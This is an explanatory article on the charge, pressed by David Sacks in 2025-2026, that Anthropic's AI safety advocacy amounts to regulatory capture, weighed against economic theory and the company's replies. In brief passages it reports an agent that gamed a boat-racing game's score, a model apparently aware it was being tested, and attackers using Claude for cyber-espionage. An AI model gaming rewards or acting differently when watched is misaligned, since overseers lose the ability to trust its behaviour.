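# AI Safety Advocacy Toward Governments and the Charge of Regulatory Capture

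## What David Sacks alleged in 2025 and how Anthropic answered

Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems ask governments to regulate them for safety reasons. They warn that these systems could escape human control or help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and they want laws that require every leading developer to take precautions. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is the most prominent of these companies.

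Critics suspect Anthropic of a commercial motive, because a rich company can afford to follow rules that a small competitor cannot. They accuse it of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve a private interest instead of the public. Anthropic's defenders point to what the company calls a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push its competitors to match them. On this theory, laws extend those practices to companies that would not have adopted them on their own. A third group holds that AI companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules.

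The best-known version of the capture accusation is a two-sentence post about Anthropic that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, published on X on 14 October 2025. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. Donald Trump chose him for the new role of "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Reuters reported his departure from that role on 26 March 2026, the day he announced it, though CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* puts it in May. He is now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal committee of industry and academic experts.

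Sacks also has money in the industry. According to the September 2026 Hindustan Times article *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, the government's ethics office required his firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings. The firm still holds stakes in many AI startups, the group he accused Anthropic of harming.

Two of Anthropic's founders were on the other side. Jack Clark, its head of policy at the time, is a former technology journalist who worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, before he helped start Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was his colleague at OpenAI.

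### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks had distrusted Anthropic's warnings for months. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article praising him, he said on *All-In* in May 2025 that job losses and loss of control over AI were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping these worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He saw an agenda behind the hype.

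In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published on 13 October, Clark (2025) reproduced a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But people who look closely at present AI systems, Clark said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", and he gave reasons. Anthropic's tests of its Sonnet 4.5 model, released the month before, had found more signs that the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. In 2016, he and Amodei had written about an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game but never finished the race, because it scored more by circling through the same high-score barrel, crashing and catching fire each time. AI tools were also already writing some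 of the code for their successors.

The policy part of the speech is short and rather mild. Clark asked his colleagues to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public. He invited the public to make companies like his own publish data on employment, mental health and AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. He did not ask for licences, government approval of new models or limits on anyone's research. His remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" looks less mild to a suspicious reader.

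Sacks answered the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He was responding to Clark's post about the essay (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), but the essay hardly mentions legislation. Sacks presumably had Anthropic's other activities in mind, above all its support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols.

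Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held a slightly different view in a few. He said it had backed SB 53 only because Congress had produced nothing, and would have preferred a single federal standard. On X he added that simple rules, with thresholds that protect startups, could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and he likened such rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also said a company might want modest rules early to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought nuclear power had suffered.

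Others took sides within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who worked on AI policy with Sacks, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, defended Anthropic about a week after the first post. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that it was trying, along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, to release AI safely. Hoffman also disclosed that Greylock had invested in Anthropic.

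Hoffman praised how Anthropic builds and releases products but did not address its lobbying, so his praise had no bearing on whether Sacks was right. Sacks replied by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sacks also disputed a Bloomberg report that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of Anthropic. He noted that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

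On 21 October, Amodei (2025) gave the company's formal reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He did not name Sacks and referred only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. Much of the statement sets out common ground with the Trump administration, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, praise for the president's AI Action Plan, and the hiring of Republicans as well as Democrats. Another part defends Claude against the complaint that it leans left, which Sacks had not raised in his post. Perhaps a third of the text bears on the charge of capture.

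### What "regulatory capture" means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry obtains regulation for itself, and that this regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected that any industry with enough political power would use the state to control who may enter its market, and that the resulting rules would often slow the growth of new firms. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a narrow meaning, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it, from a broad one, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, including taxes and research law.

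In arguments about AI, people use the phrase for three different things:

- **Control of the regulator.** A company gains such a hold over an agency, through jobs, money or shared outlook, that the agency stops enforcing the rules against it. Critics said this of the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.
- **Rules that hurt rivals.** A company supports a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the company itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Nobody in government need be corrupt or even friendly to the company, and an honest agency may enforce the rule to the letter.
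- **Weak rules.** Companies use their influence to make a law so mild that it changes little, or to prevent one altogether. The whole industry may gain from this, small firms included, and the public bears the loss.

Each charge requires different evidence. Evidence that a company controls the regulator would come from who staffs and funds the agency. Evidence of harm to rivals would come from which companies a law binds and what each pays to comply, and evidence of weak rules from comparing early drafts with what legislators passed. The remedies also conflict, since a critic of weak rules usually wants a stricter law, while a critic of harm to rivals may want no law at all. One law can deserve both complaints if it barely affects large developers but is too burdensome for small ones.

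Sacks used "regulatory capture" to mean harm to Anthropic's rivals. In October 2025 no federal agency had the power to approve or block an AI model, so there was little for Anthropic to take control of. He complained that states were making too many rules, not that the rules were too soft, and he named startups as the victims.

His later statements fit the same reading. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, he predicted that models would queue for approval as drivers do at a motor vehicle office, and that the scheme would "become pure regulatory capture". This is the closest he comes to the narrow meaning of regulatory capture, since such a body would at least be a regulator that someone could capture.

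In October 2026 Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post, which allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Early that December he said that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious", according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary that shares his suspicion. He again objected that the threshold would cover small companies. Sacks is the source for the claims that Anthropic wrote the draft and lobbied for the threshold.

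Stigler described industries that wanted regulation for themselves, while Sacks describes a single company that wants it when much of its industry does not. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". A company in that position may be burdening its competitors, or it may just hold a different opinion.

### The four claims and Amodei's answers

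Sacks made four claims in two sentences: that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI, that it does so as part of a plan to obtain favourable rules, that it is mainly responsible for state AI bills, and that those bills damage startups. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a company can profit from a warning that is true, or exaggerate a danger without a plan.

Amodei gave his fullest answer on startups. He wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic has tens of thousands of startup customers, who are among its most important, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". The exemption is a good answer as far as SB 53 goes, because Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, had backed a rule that applied to itself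 and not to small companies. (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* called the line a profit threshold, which would have been a different rule, since a company can have high revenue and no profit.) However, Amodei discussed only one state law, while Sacks had written of a frenzy of state regulation.

The point about customers is weaker because Amodei's statement does not distinguish startups that are Anthropic's customers from startups that compete with it. A startup that builds a product on Claude pays Anthropic, while one that trains its own model, or adapts an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, takes business away from it. Anthropic's interest in its customers gives it no reason to protect its competitors. Sacks did not make this distinction in 2025 either, though by December 2026 he was complaining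 specifically about startups that adapt open-weight models.

Amodei explained Anthropic's conduct on the state AI bills but did not say how large a part it had played in them. He confirmed that the company had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and noted that many other organisations had too and that the Senate had rejected it by 99 votes to 1. He also confirmed that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and gave Clark's reason, that Congress was too slow. The Senate vote counts against Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible", because one company is unlikely to have swayed 99 senators, but it is weaker evidence about who started the state bills. Sacks listed no bills and gave no evidence of Anthropic's role in any of them.

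Amodei only partly answered the claim that Anthropic had a plan. He denied that it had any interest in hurting startups and described it as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. He did not address the accusation that Anthropic uses fear to get the rules it wants. It is hard to see what he could have written to convince a sceptic, since a company with such a plan would issue the same denial. A company's requests, and what it would give up if they were granted, are better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's statements.

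Amodei did not reply directly to the claim of exaggeration, but he promised to speak "honestly about risks and benefits". Clark's essay had offered some evidence the week before. The boat and the Sonnet 4.5 tests are good evidence that developers do not fully control or understand what they build. They do not show how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one might come, and Sacks had disputed severity and timing in May. Clark's more vivid lines, such as his certainty that the thing in the dark "is coming to life", go beyond his examples, though he said in a preface that his policy views do not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

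Sacks has not dropped the claim. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But in a post on X that month, reprinted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he told the companies "I don't see what you see in the lab" and said he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. If he can't see the models, he is poorly placed to say that warnings about them are overblown. The rest of the post was mostly about motive, and in it he told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". That complaint could be fair even if the danger were real.

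## The case that safety advocacy is a strategy against rivals

Sacks accused Anthropic of a strategy but did not explain how it would work. Investors, rival companies and defenders of open-weight models had been explaining it since 2023. They argue that a safety rule costs every company about the same to obey, since a startup needs lawyers, testers and documents just as a large company does, so the rule is hardest on small companies. They say the large companies that ask for rules know this, and make frightening claims because legislators seldom burden a young industry unless voters are worried about it. The critics conclude that warnings about AI benefit the companies that issue them, even if the warnings are true.

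Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, gave an early version in a talk in September 2023. He showed the audience a newspaper headline about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urging the Senate to regulate AI, and remarked that "Sam's just getting started", as Fortune (2023) reported. The leading companies, he said, were spreading a negative message about open-source models "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". (Critics in 2023 mostly said "open source" where people now say "open-weight".)

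On 29 October, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were attempting a regulatory capture of the industry, Futurism reported. He predicted that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control AI platforms and with them "people's entire digital diet", according to DailyAI. By contrast, he thought that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, who warn of catastrophe, were only "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research.

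Companies made this charge too. In December 2023 Meta, which gave its own models away, joined IBM in launching the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, called the warnings about open models "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach" and compared them to Microsoft's past opposition to open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office. O'Brien observed in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (2023) that technology leaders were asking for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that favoured them.

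### Raising rivals' costs

Economists had described the mechanism decades earlier. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared two ways for a large firm to hurt a competitor. The first is predatory pricing, or selling at a loss until the competitor gives up. This is expensive because the large firm sells more and so loses money faster, and any reward comes later. The second is to raise the competitor's costs, which can pay even if the competitor stays in business. A firm with higher costs soon sells less, so the large firm can raise its price or its market share. The methods Salop and Scheffman listed included exclusive contracts, supplier boycotts, advertising races and government regulation. They wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

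Their model has one dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that follow it. A rule helps the dominant firm if it raises the price that firm can charge, at its present output, by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. In symbols, the rule pays when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (what they spend to produce one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by ε percent and the small firms expand their output by εₛ percent. If the dominant firm has half the market and ε and εₛ both equal 1, the right-hand side is one third. A rule that adds $3 to the small firms' marginal cost would then raise the dominant firm's profit as long as its own average cost rose by less than $1.

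A company can therefore gain from a rule that it must also obey, which weakens the defence that the rule would bind the company too. Salop and Scheffman even found that a rule that costs every firm the same can raise the whole industry's profits, if something keeps newcomers out and buyers do not cut back much when prices rise.

But the model fits AI safety laws less neatly than the critics assume. It depends on marginal cost, and publishing a safety protocol costs the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival little reason to raise its prices or sell less. It helps the dominant firm mainly by driving a rival out or discouraging one from starting, which Salop and Scheffman also allowed for. So the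 critics' case depends on compliance costs being large enough to force companies out or deter new ones.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | The same, if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |

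Without an exemption, the critics are right that the law would hurt small firms most. The $50 billion firm would hardly notice it, while a cost of 10% of revenue may exceed the $100 million firm's entire profit, if it makes one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives a real example: California's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of the state's 2018 privacy law. Dickinson, a law professor who would rather leave new technology to existing law, adds that dominant technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices. Such a company pays even less than the table suggests, because it already does what the rule requires. Anthropic, for example, had published a safety framework, its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them, well before SB 53 made such documents compulsory.

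The obvious fix is to exempt small firms, as SB 53 does. In the example, the exemption removes the $100 million firm's burden and leaves the $600 million firm with the heaviest one. A firm just above the threshold, with revenue of $501 million, pays 2% of its revenue, about a hundred times the share that the $50 billion firm pays. A firm that grows from $490 million to $510 million adds $20 million in revenue but also $10 million in compliance costs, so it would have been better off not growing unless more than half of the added revenue is profit before those costs.

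A dominant firm may not object to this result, because a company with $600 million in revenue is more likely to challenge it than one with $5 million. The exemption therefore addresses the complaint about startups but not a similar complaint about middle-sized companies, which Sacks did not make in 2025. That complaint would be more serious if the real cost were high, but 2% of revenue would seldom ruin a developer that spends far more than that on computing power.

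The best reply to the premise about fixed costs is that delay, which is not a fixed cost, may cost more than paperwork. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in June 2026 to government limits on who could use new models. In a passage that Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduced, he explained that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. If a model earns its money in six months, a one-month wait costs about a sixth of it. That loss grows with revenue and is largest for the leading companies. But a startup facing the same delay may have nothing else to sell and only a year's cash in the bank. A rule that delays only the most capable models thus hurts Anthropic and OpenAI more than the companies behind them, while a rule that delays every model may hurt the smaller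 companies more.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Hoffman's 2025 defence of Anthropic amounted to vouching for the company's character. A well-known theory in the economics of regulation explains why this would not settle whether its safety advocacy is a strategy against rivals, even if everything he said were true.

When the economist Bruce Yandle took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, he found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this through the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut the competition for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added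 that the bootleggers could rely on the Baptists to watch over enforcement. It also argued that bootleggers cared more about the details of a rule than its principle. Because they wanted "to limit competition, not intake", they would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in a 2023 essay on the firm's website. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He argued that reformers wanted to tame the big banks, but the banks took over the law, and those once considered too big to fail are now much larger. Their growth is weak evidence of capture, since banks can grow for many reasons and he didn't estimate how large they would have become without the law. "Even when the Baptists are right",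 he wrote, the bootleggers use them as cover, and he said this was happening with AI regulation. He granted that the Baptists' arguments should also be considered on their merits, and went on to dispute them.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was gentler, calling many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and saying it was unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. It argued that capture does not require cynicism even from the companies, some of which may share the advocates' fears. In its account, the resulting rules still impose costs on smaller firms and potential entrants, as though industry had lobbied for them directly. LeCun's 2023 post fits the same pattern, with Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists and the three chief executives as the bootleggers.

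Sincerity therefore neither refutes nor supports the charge. The theory is also easy to overuse, because almost any popular rule benefits some company, and a critic who looks for a bootlegger will nearly always find one. Yandle's argument explains why a law passes but does not show whether the law is good. Closing the bars on Sunday might have reduced drunkenness as well as enriching the bootleggers. In his original story, the moralists and the profiteers are different people, whereas Sacks accuses one company of being both. Yandle came closer to that case in 1999, when he described firms in the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty as bootleggers "in Baptist costumes".

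His remark about details makes the theory more useful, because anyone can check the details of a law. The clues he listed include stricter requirements for new plants than for existing ones, clauses that spare firms already in the market, and rules that prescribe a particular technology. SB 53 does close to the opposite of the first two, since it binds the largest developers and spares newcomers. But it also made compulsory something Anthropic already did, which is the pattern Dickinson warned about.

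The premise that the companies know who bears the cost of regulation needs little proof. Altman told senators in 2023 that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, though he added that "we still need them to comply with things", Fortune reported. Anthropic proposed a revenue exemption for SB 53, so it almost certainly understood that the law would otherwise burden small firms. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it used that knowledge to shield the companies that Sacks says it set out to harm.

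### Whether frightening claims buy favourable rules

In November 2025 LeCun made the charge over a report in which Anthropic said attackers had used its Claude model to run a cyber-espionage campaign with almost no human oversight. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, had responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun answered that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to stoke fear and wanted rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

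The episode supports one part of the critics' argument, since a company published an alarming finding and a senator asked for regulation at once. But the attackers had misused a closed model that Anthropic itself sells and monitors, which is poor evidence that closed models are safe. If the report was accurate, Murphy was reacting to a real attack, and it is hard to see what else Anthropic should have done with the information. LeCun's criticism therefore depends mostly on whether the report was "questionable". That is a technical question, and the profit Anthropic might make from the report does not answer it.

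Other critics complain that Anthropic asks for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* faults Amodei for wanting transparency laws first and binding rules later, an approach that "does not match the scale and urgency of the threats he describes". If Anthropic were spreading fear to burden its rivals with heavy regulation, it would presumably ask for stricter rules than it does.

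Sacks and his allies answer that a modest law prepares the way for a strict one. Anthropic's requests have grown. In 2025 it supported a law that required developers to publish safety protocols, and by July 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says he also wants the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent tests, and objects that only wealthy companies could afford such testing. But AI systems became far more capable over the same period, so a sincere advocate would also have asked for more.

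### The All-In dispute of August 2026

The fullest public argument between the two sides began on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign that Amodei wanted Anthropic and the government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026).

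Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked another participant for "setting the record straight", but he maintained that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied the remark himself. None of this is good evidence of what Amodei said or wants, because the quotation is second-hand and disputed by his company, and its believability mostly shows what people already thought of him.

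In a reply on X on 15 August, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely, and said that everything depends on what the regulation contains. He argued that fair institutions can spread power out, much as a formal court protects a weak defendant better than a mob does. He also claimed that at Anthropic "we try very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller competitors. He gave three kinds of evidence. The California bills exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The federal testing that Anthropic favours would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them. His preferred version of pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development that some critics call a cartel, would hold back the very best models but not the ones catching up.

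This answers the critics in their own terms. If the rules work as he describes, they raise the leaders' costs more than anyone else's, and the predator in Salop and Scheffman's model wants the reverse. The exemptions are also on the public record, so anyone can check them. The other two kinds of evidence are promises about the design of rules that did not yet exist, and Amodei said he would have to see the details of the administration's testing plan. His answer is also weaker for a company that has nearly caught up than for smaller competitors. Such a company loses the lighter treatment just as it becomes a threat, and Anthropic can easily absorb the cost of a test, with revenue running at $65 billion a year by Kahn's account.

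Sacks answered by calling any regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI". He wrote that queues for approval would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute" while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

The DMV argument and the capture argument are in tension, because a queue that hobbled the American technology sector would also hobble Anthropic, which would have to wait each time it released a frontier model. Both can still hold, since a company already selling popular models keeps earning while it waits and a newcomer does not. But that requires the agency to make newcomers wait, and Amodei was proposing lighter tests for them.

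Kahn took Amodei's side. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he conceded that chains probably find the rules easier to follow than family businesses do. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where a newcomer needs an enormous sum for computing power even before any regulation applies. Kahn also noted that China's laws on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. These laws differ from the approval process that Sacks feared, so they only partly answer him.

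Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, which he said feeds opposition to data centres and makes business harder for AI companies. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear is a clever commercial strategy. If the warnings lose the industry customers and building permits, Anthropic is harmed too, so the strategy makes sense only if the company expects to gain more from the rules than it loses. Amodei denied that he had turned the public against AI and attributed the hostility to a long-standing "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that both Amodei and Altman had recently softened their warnings about job losses as their companies prepared to go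 public. Commercial pressure seems to have favoured less alarm, at least about jobs.

### Open-weight models and the timing of the warnings

Critics also question the motive for these warnings, saying that the leading American companies warn more loudly as open-weight models catch up with them. The commercial threat is real. According to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind and give away the kind of product that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. The R Street Institute adds that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

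Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies' request for a slowdown came at a "very suspicious" time, as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thought the companies had both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopolies, likewise believes that many of the views are "very genuinely held". Wilcox (2026), a software engineer and business adviser writing in *The Blaze*, instead treats Anthropic's warnings, its support for limits on chip exports and its suspicion of open-weight models as one long campaign to rig the industry's rules.

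Timing alone cannot decide between these readings, because the progress that brings an open-weight model close to the frontier also makes it better at finding security holes or explaining how to grow a virus. Some of the events also came too early to fit a simple version of the argument. Clark and Amodei were writing about misbehaving AI agents in 2016, before they had a company to protect, and Gurley was already accusing the industry of attacking open models in 2023. A critic could still show that the warnings follow the competition by counting them each year and comparing the counts with the models' capabilities and the size of the gap between open-weight and frontier models, but Loke and Wilcox do not do this.

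There is some direct evidence of a commercial motive, most of it about OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping its models closed, though he expected the safety reason to grow. In March 2025, according to Dickinson, OpenAI described the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the American government ban DeepSeek's models. Whatever a company's reasons, asking the government to ban a competitor's product is the conduct the critics describe.

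Anthropic's case is less clear. The Washington Examiner piece cites Amodei's statement to the Senate that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", and quotes the commentator Arnaud Bertrand's paraphrase, "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". In July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, Amodei responded in an Anthropic statement that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that banning American companies from using them would protect firms like his without stopping criminals.

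He asked for three other things: a halt to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Of these, the chip controls best fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, and they fit it much better than SB 53 does. Chips are essential for training and running a model, so making them scarce raises a rival's marginal cost, which is the cost that matters in Salop and Scheffman's model. The rivals include the Chinese companies that publish open weights, and the controls cost Anthropic next to nothing. The controls would therefore favour Amodei's company even if his reason for them, national security, is sound. He fears that authoritarian governments will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their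 own people, and he argues that without American chips China cannot build stronger models than the United States can.

Critics could also make more of a tension in his position. In his August post he said that AI concentrates power by its nature because of scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more computing power on them. He wrote that open weights only shift power towards whoever has the most chips. If so, Anthropic hardly needs the law to protect its position. But if rivals can close the gap within months and give the result away, the company has a strong motive to want protection. His July statement partly reconciles these two pictures, since he says there that distillation lets Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips.

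The testing proposal treats open and closed models alike on paper, but it may not do so in practice. Amodei noted that developers can hardly put guardrails on open weights or monitor their use, and that they cannot withdraw the weights after release. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people publish "abliterated" copies of open models, with the tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. A test that checks only for refusals would therefore be meaningless for an open model. A test that measures what a model can do without refusals would fail many capable open models, while a closed model with the same knowledge could pass because its owner controls access. This second test is very close to the product standard that excludes rivals at little cost to the firm that backs it. It is also the test a regulator would choose if the models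 really could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he pointed to training methods that might make them safer. He did not say how capable a model must be before it needs a test, or who would pay to test a model that its developer gives away.

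## The case that engagement with governments extends a race to the top

In August 2026 Amodei answered Sacks by saying that Anthropic's proposals would slow Anthropic more than its smaller competitors. That does not explain why a company would want such rules. Since 2023, Anthropic has explained this by describing a safety law as the last step of a process that begins inside a single company.

### How a practice is supposed to spread

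*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives the fullest account of the race to the top. Amodei uses the phrase to mean "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and relying on something like market pressure to make other companies follow. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Suppose Anthropic adopts a new practice, such as publishing its tests for dangerous abilities, and some recruits choose Anthropic over a competitor because of it. Amodei says he asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. A company that keeps losing researchers over a practice has a selfish reason to copy it, so the process doesn't depend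 on goodwill. Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He adds that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that detailed public accounts of the risks help outsiders oversee the industry.

Amodei names no practice, competitor or recruit, so outsiders cannot check his claim that this happens "almost without fail". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but worries that some recruits tell a new employer what it wants to hear. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so candidates have a reason to praise its safety practices. The company they reject may overestimate how much researchers care about those practices. A false impression can still lead a company to adopt a practice, but gives it little reason to keep one that proves expensive.

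Some safety improvements spread easily because they are also good for business. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of unreliable models. Customers complain, the developer rushes out a fix, and its competitors then have to find one too. But customers who notice bad code can't tell whether the developer skipped testing if the model would help with biological weapons, and most victims of a disaster would not be customers. The essay concludes that competition can push companies to be safer without making all of them safe enough, and that the race to the top needs rules that raise the minimum.

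### From practice to law

Amodei also thinks competition is not enough, and he has long supported regulation alongside it. Fortune (2025) reported that he championed both regulation and voluntary safety policies to avoid a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks. In a June 2025 essay against the proposed freeze on state AI laws, he warned that companies might lose their incentive to be open as models grew more complex, according to the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Anthropic (2025) used the same argument when it endorsed SB 53. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and several competitors already followed, and that without a law, labs might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A law can also apply to companies that never adopted the practices.

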